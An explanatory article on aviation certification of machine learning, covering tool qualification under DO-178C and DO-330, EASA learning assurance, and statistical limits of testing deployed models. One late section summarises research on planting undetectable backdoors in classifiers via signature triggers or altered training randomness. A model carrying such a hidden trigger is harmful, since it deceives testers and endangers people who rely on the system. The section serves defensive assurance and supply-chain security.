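# Qualifying machine learning training tools and verifying deployed models

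## What are a training toolchain and a deployed inference implementation?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. During training, a computer works through examples to find good settings for those values. Inference is the later stage, in which the trained function receives new inputs and returns answers. The two stages usually run on different machines and in different software.

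The training toolchain is the software and hardware that turn data into a trained model. It includes the programs that prepare the data, the framework in which engineers write the model, the numerical libraries and compilers that the framework uses, and the processors that do the arithmetic. The deployed inference implementation includes the inference model, which is a converted and often compressed copy of the trained model, and the runtime, which is the software that executes the inference model on the target hardware.

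Assurance means showing someone who can withhold approval that a system will do what it should. For ordinary software, they can examine a program that people wrote. But a model's values are learned in training, and the deployed copy differs from the one that engineers trained. Civil aviation has precise terms for both difficulties, which are easier to learn from a small example.

### From images to a trained model

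Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, use a network that reads handwritten digits. An avionics network, such as a runway detector, would go through the same steps. The report, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss avionics company, describes work from 2020 and 2021, so the tools it names date from then.

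The data pipeline runs first. It scales each picture to a 32 by 32 grid of grey values, attaches the label that a person gave it, and sorts the pictures into sets for training, tuning and the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the other two (concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02). The aircraft later has to scale its camera images in the same way as the pipeline.

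Next, an engineer describes the network in a framework, a software library for building and training models. Cima and colleagues treat PyTorch and TensorFlow as the de facto standard. The digit network has eleven operations. Two are convolutions, which slide a small grid of numbers over the image, multiply it by the values it covers at each position, and add up the products. Others replace negative values with zero or keep only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Three "linear" layers then combine what remains into ten scores, one per digit, and a last operation turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the convolutions and linear layers, including the constants that each layer adds. This network has 81,194 of them. The operations and the connections between them form the computational graph, which together with the weights defines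 the function.

Training repeats a cycle. In the forward pass the framework runs a batch of images through the graph and computes a loss, *L*, which measures how wrong the answers are. In the backward pass it works out how much each weight contributed to the loss, using the chain rule of calculus. If a weight *w* belongs to an operation *f*, whose output feeds *h*, whose output feeds the loss, then

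∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) · (∂h/∂f) · (∂f/∂w)

The framework nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss and starts again, possibly millions of times.

PyTorch itself does little of this arithmetic. It calls a kernel library, such as NVIDIA's cuDNN, which contains fast routines for standard operations. These routines run on an accelerator, a processor built to perform many multiplications and additions at once, most commonly a graphics processing unit (GPU). Between the library and the accelerator are another software layer (CUDA, for NVIDIA's chips) and a driver. TensorFlow alone contained more than 9,500 C++ source files and 3,000 Python files in April 2021, according to Cima and colleagues, and several of the lower layers are proprietary. Cima and colleagues add that a developer who rents cloud machines also has to show that someone else's computer executed the expected instructions.

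So it is hard to guarantee what the training stack computes. But according to the same report, a training computer does not have to work in real time, and it does not have to be very reliable as long as somebody detects its errors. Much of the argument over training tools is about whether that condition is met.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

When training ends, the engineer freezes the model. The framework's export functions turn the weights from variables into constants and remove anything used only for training, such as the backward pass. Some operations also change their behaviour at this point. Dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network during training and must stop doing so in service. The digit network is an easy case because it contains no such operations.

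An exporter then writes the frozen model to an exchange format, commonly the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), an open format with its own definitions of graphs, data types and operators. Translation errors can first occur at this step. A convolution in PyTorch becomes a convolution in ONNX and then a convolution in the runtime, and Cima and colleagues warn that the PyTorch and runtime convolutions may treat edges differently, attach different meanings to a parameter or its default, or encode the input differently.

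Some such errors are easier to notice than others, as two examples from the digit network show. At one point the network halves each side of a 13 by 13 grid of values, and PyTorch drops the leftover row and column to get 6 by 6. Software that rounded up would produce 7 by 7, and the program would fail at once because the next layer accepts 576 numbers and would receive 784. If training used brightness values from 0 to 1 but the deployed code supplied values from 0 to 255, the program would still run, but its answers would be worse.

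The next step in many projects is quantization, which means storing the weights in fewer bits and often computing with fewer bits too. The quantization tool may be part of the framework or the compiler. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 would shrink the digit network's weights from about 325 kilobytes to about 81.

A model compiler then translates the graph into instructions for the target hardware. Cima and colleagues give the example of Apache TVM, which fuses neighbouring operations and selects efficient routines for a particular chip. If the model compiler outputs source code, an ordinary compiler turns that into machine code. If the target is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures, further tools lay out the logic.

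In the aircraft, the compiled model runs on an embedded processor, usually alongside a real-time operating system and drivers. The digit network needs roughly 275,000 multiplications per image, a light load for an ordinary processor, but useful vision systems need far more. By a coarse estimate in the EASA and Daedalean report, a detector that examines six 12-megapixel images a second can require about ten trillion operations a second and have some 100 million weights. General-purpose processors with certification evidence were too slow for that when the report appeared, and GPU makers kept the inner workings of their chips secret. This pushes developers towards custom hardware and therefore custom compilers.

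### Why the order of addition changes the result

Even a conversion without any mistake can change the output. Computers store most real numbers approximately. The 64-bit format known as double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimal. The processor rounds after every addition, so the grouping matters:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

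0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 rounds to 0.30000000000000004, and some of the excess remains after the second addition. In the second line, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5, so there is no excess. Both results are correct under the rules of floating-point arithmetic, and they differ by about 0.0000000000000001.

Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, with only 24 significant binary digits, and add long lists of them. Each output of the digit network's first linear layer is a sum of 576 products. A simple program adds them from first to last. A GPU splits the list into groups, sums the groups in parallel and then combines the partial sums. Kernel libraries include several routines for the same convolution, and cuDNN has functions that search for the fastest one, so a new chip or input size can change the order of addition.

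Cima and colleagues therefore distinguish the abstract function, which the graph defines unambiguously, from any implementation of it. The digit network illustrates the distinction, though they do not mention this. Its three linear layers have nothing between them, so a single linear layer could replace them and define the same mathematical function, but every rounding step would differ. They also write that practitioners "unanimously confirm" differences in behaviour when a model moves between environments, even from TensorFlow to PyTorch, but they give no measurements of how large the differences are.

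A discrepancy in the last digits changes a classifier's answer only when two scores nearly tie, but it rules out the simplest check, which would be to require identical outputs from the trained model and the inference model. EASA instead asks developers to state a tolerance, the largest difference between the two outputs that they will accept. However, a tolerance that allows for rounding can also let a small defect go undetected.

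### The terms that aviation uses

An aircraft function's design assurance level (DAL) depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. Each individual piece of software or hardware also has its own item level.

Machine learning has entered at the lower end of this scale. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed to a way for it to show compliance. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly an insider's account. They report that EASA will at first accept no machine learning component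 that includes items at level A or B.

The central standard for conventional airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. Both the FAA and EASA accept it as the means of showing that software meets their rules. In outline, the developer derives software requirements from the system's requirements, refines them into a design, writes code to that design and compiles it. Reviewers check each stage against the one before. Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, because code the tests miss may do something nobody asked for. According to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must trace every function to a documented requirement and also examine invalid inputs and equipment failures.

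Two parts of this scheme fail for a neural network. No one can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and the coverage measure no longer distinguishes thorough tests from weak ones. Every input exercises all the network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note.

Standards of this kind consist largely of objectives, which are things the developer has to establish, often by a method of their own choosing. For instance, one objective in EASA's concept paper is to evaluate the inference model on the test set and record the result.

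Certification credit is an authority's acceptance that an activity, or the output of a tool, satisfies such an objective. If the engineers measure the digit network's accuracy on a GPU workstation and offer the figure as evidence about the aircraft, they are seeking credit from the training environment. EASA expects them to document that credit and qualify the environment accordingly. Tool qualification is the process that justifies relying on a tool's output without checking it in full. The standard for it, DO-330, has five levels of rigour.

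EASA and Daedalean proposed a W-shaped process in 2020 to fit learning into this system. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down the left side from requirements to implementation and up the right side through testing. The W puts a second V inside the first. In the left half, which covers learning, the developer manages the data, plans and carries out the training, and verifies the trained model on the test set. In the right half, which covers implementation, the developer converts the model, builds it into software or hardware, and verifies the inference model, again with the test set. A final check covers the data and the learning again to confirm that the earlier verification was complete. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for planned actions that give confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process were found and corrected.

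The separation works only because the weights stay fixed. EASA does not currently accept systems that keep learning in operation. If an optimization after training changes the model's behaviour, EASA requires it to be verified on the learning side of the W.

This guidance is still changing. Issue 02 describes itself as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August, which would extend the scope to reinforcement learning and to systems with more autonomy. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward domain-specific requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, an industry standard with a similar W-shaped process, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), was due in mid-2026, with a first edition limited to levels C and D. EUROCAE is the European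 standards body developing it with SAE, and the work list in its *WG 114* gives June 2027 as the target for a companion volume of supporting information.

Two questions follow from the shape of the W. The first is whether an error can enter through the training tools and make the weights wrong before anyone tests them. This would happen if a fault in the data pipeline attached the wrong labels to some training images. The second is whether an error can enter after testing, so that the model in service differs from the model that passed. The brightness mistake in the digit network would be an error of this kind.

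Regulators do not give the training toolchain and the deployed implementation equal weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. If thorough tests of the deployed model could reveal every error that matters, how its weights were produced would matter much less. The draft standard does include a special check of the deployed model. The developer must assess its fidelity to the trained model after the software and hardware are integrated, because examining those items one at a time cannot establish it.

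## When does DO-330 require a tool to be qualified, and how strictly?

DO-330, or ED-215 in Europe, was written for use in several industries, and each industry has to define which tools need qualification and how to choose the level (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). For airborne software, section 12.2 of DO-178C does both. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. Qualification is meant to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, according to the passage of DO-178C reproduced in *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* by LDRA, which sells testing tools.

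### When someone else checks the output

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) breaks the question of when a tool must be qualified into cases. The forum is a user group of EUROCAE and RTCA, the American body that publishes the DO standards, and its papers are not official guidance.

A tool needs no qualification if the developer does not use it to show compliance with an objective. A tool that could introduce an error into the software needs no qualification if someone verifies its output independently of the tool. That output may be requirements, source code, executable code or the parameter files that a program loads. A tool that can only overlook an error needs no qualification if someone independently verifies its output and confirms the activity that the tool replaces. The developer has to qualify the tool in every other case.

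Because of these exemptions, projects do not usually qualify even their compilers. A compiler could easily put an error into an aircraft's software, but the tests of the finished program also check the compiler's output. Whether a tool needs qualification therefore depends as much on the rest of the project, particularly the quality of its tests, as on the tool itself. One test case can reach full code coverage of a neural network, so a developer who wanted the same exemption for a model compiler would need an argument other than code coverage that the tests would expose the compiler's errors.

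A second tool can check the unqualified tool's output, under conditions that Pothon summarizes from an appendix to DO-330. The checking tool must itself be qualified and must cover every objective that applies to the output. The unqualified tool must not interfere with it, and no single error may affect both tools. Separate teams or different methods help prevent a shared error, but a library that both tools use could still cause one. This arrangement is attractive because a checker can only miss errors, and at any given software level such a tool needs a lower qualification level than one that can insert them.

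### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sorts tools by the harm an error in the tool could do. Criterion 1 applies when the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. Criterion 3 applies when the tool automates some verification and could only fail to detect an error. Pothon's example is a program that checks source code against a coding standard, for which the developer claims credit for that objective only.

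Criterion 2 applies when the developer uses the result of such a verification tool to justify dropping other work as well. Suppose an analysis tool shows that a program can never divide by zero. If the developer claims only that, criterion 3 applies. If the developer also cancels the tests that would have fed zeros to the program, criterion 2 applies to the same tool. Pothon explains that the criteria differ because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, each of which may catch what another missed, and the broader claim removes a layer.

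The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). The table follows the FAA advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which accepts DO-330 for tool qualification and which the FAA lists as active. The European counterpart is EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

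| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss an error, when the result also justifies dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: miss an error, with no wider claim | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Requirements for tools that can insert errors become much stricter at the higher software levels, while those for verification tools stay near the least strict end of the scale at every level. A plausible reason is that a fault in a verification tool does harm only if the software already contains an error that the tool misses, whereas a fault in a generator can create the error by itself.

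A developer can propose a lower level, but the authority has to agree to it. An appendix to DO-330 discusses when a developer might do this, considering how significant the claimed credit is and how likely other activities are to catch the same errors. DO-178B, the previous edition of the software standard, had a similar note that was hard to apply in practice, and Pothon doubts the new text will be any easier to apply.

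### What the developer has to show

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool must meet 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software. Most tools are at TQL-5.

The work starts with the tool operational requirements, which describe what the project needs the tool to do. They can leave out functions the project will not use. The user installs the tool in the environment where the project will run it and tests it against these requirements. The user also has to validate the requirements, first by reviewing whether they are complete and relevant to the credit claimed, and then by running the tool to see whether it meets all the project's needs, including any missing from the requirements.

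Configuration control identifies and archives the exact items under qualification, so that everyone knows which version the evidence describes. Quality assurance confirms that people followed the approved plans. At every level, the user must also analyse whether any of the tool's known problems affects the operational requirements. Pothon concedes that this may be difficult when the vendor supplies no data, but the committee wanted the analysis because a known defect may reduce the credit the project can claim.

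TQL-5 requires little else. The user needs no evidence of how the vendor designed or wrote the tool, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software calls "a full black box approach". The user also doesn't need a separate tool qualification plan, although another of the forum's papers, *DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), points out that DO-330 is inconsistent on this.

At TQL-4, the tool's maker has to write requirements for everything the tool does, including features the user never asked for, give some detail of the architecture, and verify that the tool meets those requirements. At TQL-1, the full set of objectives applies, and Pothon compares the effort with that of developing the airborne software itself. The maker produces plans, requirements, a design and code, reviews each of them, tests the tool, and measures how much of its structure the tests exercise. The maker also has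 to identify ways the tool can fail in the requirements, and show through testing that it handles abnormal inputs without producing wrong output.

Two further provisions would matter for any tool that depends on many layers of other software. The first covers "external components", DO-330's term for routines that a tool calls, such as those for file handling and memory allocation. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, reviewers must check that the maker has correctly identified these components and their interfaces. At TQL-1, the tests must also exercise every component function that the tool uses. The second provision covers tools that help build or test the tool being qualified. A supporting tool that could insert an error into the tool being qualified needs the same TQL as that tool, while one that could only miss an error needs TQL-5.

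### Why qualification holds for one use

DO-178C defines tool qualification as a process for obtaining credit for a tool "within the context of a specific airborne system". The evidence required depends on the software level, the credit claimed and the environment in which the tool runs, which are specific to each project. The developer therefore states the tool's intended use in the certification plan for the aircraft's software.

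Vendors sell qualification kits. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues, 2021) says a kit may contain descriptions of the tool's functions, user instructions, error messages, requirements and test reports. It also stresses that the user keeps full responsibility for the qualification. When a vendor advertises a tool as qualified, this means at most that much of the evidence for a new project already exists.

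The vendor of a commercial tool does not build it from any particular user's operational requirements, so DO-330 splits these requirements into two parts. The vendor writes a general set and verifies the tool against it. The user adds the project's needs and limits and carries out the validation. A user who needs TQL-4 but cannot get enough data from the vendor may either produce the missing data or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim only the narrower credit.

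Experience with a tool can also support its qualification. Pothon describes a user who first qualifies a verification tool at TQL-5 and keeps all the other checks in place. If service records show that some of those checks never find an error, the user may propose dropping them and use the records to support qualification at TQL-4. This route applies only to verification tools, and the records cover only errors that somebody had a chance to find.

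A project can reuse evidence from an earlier one unchanged if the tool version, operational requirements and environment are the same and it needs no higher TQL. If only the environment changes, such as when workstations are replaced, the user can often handle the change alone by showing that the vendor's test environment still represents the new one and revisiting the user's own tests. A change to the tool itself requires an impact analysis and any re-verification that the analysis identifies. Under the FAA circular, a verification tool qualified to the older DO-178B may stay in use where TQL-5 is enough, but the developer should requalify it if the project now requires TQL-4.

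### A code generator and a coverage checker

Suppose engineers specify a level A function as a set of diagrams, and a code generator translates the diagrams into source code. If reviewers check the source code against the diagrams, as they would with handwritten code, the generator needs no qualification. If nobody checks the code, an error introduced by the generator could reach the aircraft, so the generator must be qualified to TQL-1.

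Qualification then has to show that everything in the diagrams is also in the code. The maker records every translation rule as a tool requirement, checks that the rules are right, and tests the generator against them. In return, the project can claim credit for most of the source code review. Engineers still have to analyse the longest possible running time and the memory use, which they can do only once the code exists, and someone has to confirm that the generator processed all the diagrams.

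A qualified generator also gives no assurance that the diagrams are right, since it will translate a wrong one faithfully. The compiled program still needs tests, and DO-330 describes three ways to provide them. The project can test each version of the program against the diagrams, or against the requirements engineers used to draw them. It can also rely on the generator's qualification and tests on a representative set of diagrams. This last option saves the most testing, because the tests are done once instead of with every version, but the developer has to show that it is equivalent to the tests it replaces.

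A coverage checker records which parts of the code the tests exercise. If it wrongly reports that the tests reached some code, an error there may go undetected, but the checker did not introduce it. TQL-5 is therefore enough even for level A software. The user might specify the programming language, compiler and coverage measure, then run the checker on small programs whose coverage is easy to work out by hand, including some with deliberate gaps in coverage. If the vendor's list of known problems included a miscount for some kind of loop, the project would have to avoid such loops or examine them manually. If the developer used the checker's result to justify cancelling other verification work, level A or B software would require TQL-4.

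### Road vehicles, industrial systems and the AI standards

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades how likely someone is to notice a tool's error, which DO-178C mostly treats as a yes-or-no matter. According to chip maker Renesas's summary of clause 11 of part 8, the developer works out a tool confidence level (TCL) from the tool's impact and the chance of detecting its errors.

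The impact is TI1 if a malfunction of the tool could neither introduce nor fail to detect an error in a safety-related product, and TI2 otherwise. Detection ranges from TD1 (high confidence that the process would prevent or catch the malfunction) to TD3 (low confidence). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, depending on its detection grade. TCL1 requires no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the developer chooses among past experience with the tool, assessment of its development process, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. The recommended choice depends on the safety level of the vehicle function.

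Both conventional examples are TI2 tools. A code generator whose output is thoroughly checked could be TCL1, much as in aviation. But a coverage checker whose mistakes nobody would notice could be TCL3, the most demanding class, whereas in aviation it would be TQL-5.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, is closer to the aviation scheme because it classifies tools by what they can affect. Class T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable code. Class T2 tools support testing or verification, and can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one in the code. Class T3 tools produce output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code. The coverage checker would be T2 and the code generator T3. An unqualified compiler is also T3, however well its output is tested. The Forum for Aeronautical Software warns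 that "qualification" in IEC 61508 means a quality level that a tool has before anyone uses it, so a certificate under that standard is not enough to qualify the tool for an aircraft project.

None of these schemes was written with machine learning in mind, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, was. Its clause 15 covers confidence in the tools used to build AI models, with separate parts on AI development frameworks, tools that support the AI safety lifecycle, and principles of training and evaluation. The standard's scope statement excludes specific guidance on tools that themselves use AI, such as a program that labels training images with a neural network (ISO, 2024). Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, from a consultancy that works on tool qualification, treats the principles of ISO 26262's clause 11 as directly applicable to the tools in clause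 15. Whether any such rule should apply to training frameworks in aviation is a separate question.

There is less guidance outside road vehicles. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), India's identical edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, includes an annex on applying the software part of IEC 61508 to AI components. TR 5469 is guidance without mandatory requirements, and Nemko describes it as a foundation for a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 of that specification is to set requirements that also cover using AI to design and verify safety functions.

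Workshop slides from June 2026 by ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed ISO/IEC 22440 as a draft. Its Appendix C covers classifying and qualifying AI tools. The comment period on a committee draft of the volume of examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, had closed on 11 April. Until the standard is published, developers can draw on the appendix in their arguments but cannot rely on it as a settled basis for approval. The slides also give the end of 2026 as the planned date for ED-324, later than the mid-2026 date that Bezzecchi and colleagues reported.

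## Does a training framework need to be qualified?

A framework such as PyTorch produces weights, and the weights go into the aircraft, so under DO-178C the framework is a tool that could insert an error. Without an exemption it would need TQL-4 for level D software and TQL-3 for level C. Even TQL-4 obliges the tool's maker to write requirements for everything the tool does, which is hard to imagine for thousands of source files resting on proprietary libraries. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for an exemption, and the rules seem to offer one:

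1. A tool needs qualification only if the project relies on output that nobody verifies.
2. Engineers test the trained model independently of the framework.
3. The framework therefore needs no qualification.

Compilers are exempt from qualification for the same reason. The argument is also attractive because qualifying a framework would achieve less than qualifying a code generator. A qualified generator gives assurance that the code contains everything in the diagrams, whereas a qualified framework would give assurance only that the weights are what the chosen algorithm produces from the chosen data. The model could still perform poorly because there was too little data or the network was too small. Engineers have to test for those weaknesses anyway, and the same tests should reveal many software faults.

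The rule about unverified output is established, but people disagree about whether testing a network counts as verifying it and whether the tests are really independent.

### Does a test verify the weights?

Engineers can check a compiler's output against the source code, which defines what the machine code should do. They have no such reference for a model's weights, because many different sets of weights would satisfy the same requirements and nobody can say what any single weight should be. Verification can therefore only mean checking the model's behaviour, which is how EASA uses the word in Issue 02. Under its objectives, the applicant measures the trained model's performance on the test set, tests it against each requirement, and shows that the test cases cover all the requirements. The applicant also tests the model with disturbed inputs, adverse conditions, inputs from outside the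 intended domain and inputs designed to mislead it.

DO-178C requires more verification if the weights are loaded onto the aircraft as a parameter file, a data file that changes what a program does without changing its code. All the behaviour that results from the file's contents must then be verified. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, rejected this option because they considered such verification practical for a small configuration table but impossible for a large network. If they are right, tests can support a claim that the model nearly always behaves as required, but they don't verify the framework's output in full.

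Some simple statistics show how much is left unverified. Suppose engineers draw *n* test inputs at random from the conditions the aircraft will meet, and the model fails on a fraction *p* of such inputs. The probability that every test passes is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests, which is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. A toolchain fault that spoils one input in 100,000 would go undetected in those tests with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent.

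| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 input in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 in 100 | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% |

Real projects do worse than this, because real networks fail some of their tests. If a model may be wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, 10,000 tests will produce about 500 failures, give or take 22 by chance. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 adds about ten, too few to stand out from the chance variation. The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 10,000 in under 17 minutes, but these aren't independent tests because neighbouring pictures are almost identical. The bound also no longer holds once engineers use the failures to improve the model. EASA warns that going back to the data or the training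 settings after a failed test may require a new test set.

A defender of the exemption can argue that framework faults do not matter if the requirement allows 5 per cent errors. A fault that adds one error in 100,000 does not breach such a requirement, and a perfect framework could have produced a model with far more errors. This argument is good when errors are scattered, because the next picture will often correct the last, but it is weaker when they cluster. If the fault affects only one kind of sign in low sun, the average error rate hardly changes, but the model may be wrong in every picture as the aircraft passes such a sign. This does little harm if the pilot can see the sign, but an aircraft that steers itself by the signs could end up on an active runway. The strength of the case for the exemption therefore depends on the design assurance level, even when the network and the tests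 are the same.

### When the tests share code with the training

EASA requires an independent test set, but this doesn't address software shared between training and testing. Engineers commonly test a model in the framework that trained it. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used the same two MATLAB toolboxes to train and test a network for a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images. They ran the tests on a PC and left tests on aircraft hardware out of the study because they expected those to differ little from ordinary practice, particularly at level D.

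Code shared by training and testing can hide a fault. Suppose the routine that loads the images swapped the red and blue channels. Mandatory signs, which have red backgrounds, would appear blue, and yellow information signs would appear cyan. The network would learn to recognize blue and cyan signs, and it would pass its tests because the test images went through the same routine. The aircraft's own camera software would then supply the true colours, which the network had never seen. A convolution routine that mishandled the edges of an image could cause a similar problem, because training would adjust the weights to compensate.

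The sign study had a milder problem of this kind, a toolchain fault that testing did expose. The study used a flight simulator to make 500 synthetic images and a program to calculate the position of the box around each sign. At first, the network did worse on the test images than on the images used for tuning. The researchers examined the failures and found too few training examples for some conditions, as well as errors in the image-generating setup that had made some boxes imprecise.

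It might not have done so if the fault had been more regular. The training and test images came from a random split of one synthetic collection. If the program had placed every box four pixels too low, the network would have learned to do the same, and its answers would have matched the test labels. Dmitriev and colleagues also used about 50 real pictures from cockpit videos, which they labelled by hand, but they counted a detection as correct if the predicted and labelled boxes overlapped by more than half. For a sign 15 pixels high, a vertical error of four pixels leaves an overlap of about 58 per cent, if overlap means the shared area divided by the combined area, so testing on the real pictures would probably not have revealed the fault either.

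DO-330 lets one tool check another only if no single error can affect both. A test run inside the training framework does not meet that condition. Running the complete test set on the inference model, in the aircraft's software and on the target hardware, removes most of the shared code, and EASA then no longer asks for an analysis of the differences between the training and test platforms. Training and testing may still share the labels, the data split and the scoring program. Such a test makes the case for exempting the framework from qualification much stronger, but the case then depends on these shared items being correct.

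### Claims about the training process

EASA wants some evidence about the training process that no test of the finished model can supply. In Issue 02, it asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible and for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. EASA treats reproducibility mainly as a matter of variance, so the applicant should choose a type of model that doesn't change greatly when the training data change a little. The stability analysis covers replaced data points, noise, labelling errors, different random starting weights and different settings.

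Engineers might produce this evidence for the digit network by training it ten times from different random starting weights and comparing the test scores. If a fault made the framework ignore the instruction to change the starting weights, the ten scores would be very close, and the engineers would report more stability than the training process has. Their claim would be false even if the delivered model passed every test. The framework acts as a verification tool here, so by analogy with DO-178C, TQL-5 might be enough for this claim.

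Mathematical guarantees can raise the same issue. EASA asks applicants for a bound on the gap *G* between the model's error during development and its error in operation. One classical bound, which Issue 02 reproduces, holds with probability 1 − *δ*:

*G* < √{[*d* · log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)] / *n*}

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. If *d* equalled the digit network's 81,194 weights, the bound would still allow a gap of about 51 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence with a million training images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large.

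Other bounds depend on properties of the learning algorithm, so they hold only if the framework really ran that algorithm. An applicant who relies on one is therefore seeking credit from the training environment. A bound from a fresh test set applies to any fixed set of weights, including weights from a faulty framework, provided that the engineers chose the test inputs properly and scored the answers correctly. This is probably the best technical reason to put the effort into testing instead of qualifying the framework.

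### Could a malicious framework pass every test?

The statistics above apply to accidental faults, which a random test input has some chance of triggering. An attacker can plant a fault that random tests are unlikely to trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that someone who controls the training can return a classifier that lets them change the answer on inputs prepared with a secret key but otherwise behaves normally.

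Their most general construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a key. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature hidden in tiny changes to its values. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives the normal one. A tester who can only submit inputs and observe the answers would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and normal models differ. As long as forgery is computationally infeasible, finding such an input is infeasible too, however many tests the tester can run.

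An inspector who could read the weights might find the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and her co-authors therefore also proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that an inspector cannot detect even with the weights and the training data. The attacker alters only the random numbers used in training. This result depends on a further assumption that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, and it does not cover every way of training a deep network. Neither result is evidence that any existing framework contains a backdoor.

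The theorem means that the exemption's premise about independent testing holds only against mistakes. If a model had a backdoor of this kind, 10,000 tests without a failure would correctly bound its failure rate on ordinary inputs but give no protection against inputs chosen by the attacker. Tool qualification would not solve the problem either, because at TQL-5 it is a black-box test of the tool, and at higher levels much of the evidence comes from the tool's maker, who might be the attacker. The useful precautions are security measures, such as controlling where the software came from and training the delivered model on machines and with random numbers that the suspected supplier cannot influence. EASA's concept paper likewise covers information security and learning assurance in separate sections.

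### What EASA and the FAA ask for

EASA's Objective LM-03 makes qualification depend on the credit the applicant seeks from the training environment. Unlike LM-02 and LM-04, it has no anticipated means of compliance describing how an applicant might satisfy it. Issue 02 therefore leaves applicants to propose which standard and level to use, and how to qualify an environment that includes closed GPU libraries.

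Bezzecchi and colleagues read LM-03 as conditional, so that an applicant should qualify the training environment if they want to claim that the training process reliably produces a safe model. They prefer that applicants rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed inference model and its integration. This is close to the verified-output argument, but the applicant still has to provide evidence on reproducibility and stability, which can only come from training runs.

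EASA has since stated the general rule itself. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", while a tool whose output people rely on in a safety-related activity without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The passage concerns AI-based tools that approved organizations use in their work, and a training framework is not obviously one of these. If EASA did apply the rule to frameworks, applicants would have difficulty showing that outputs were "fully" verified, because a sample of test inputs never covers everything a network might do.

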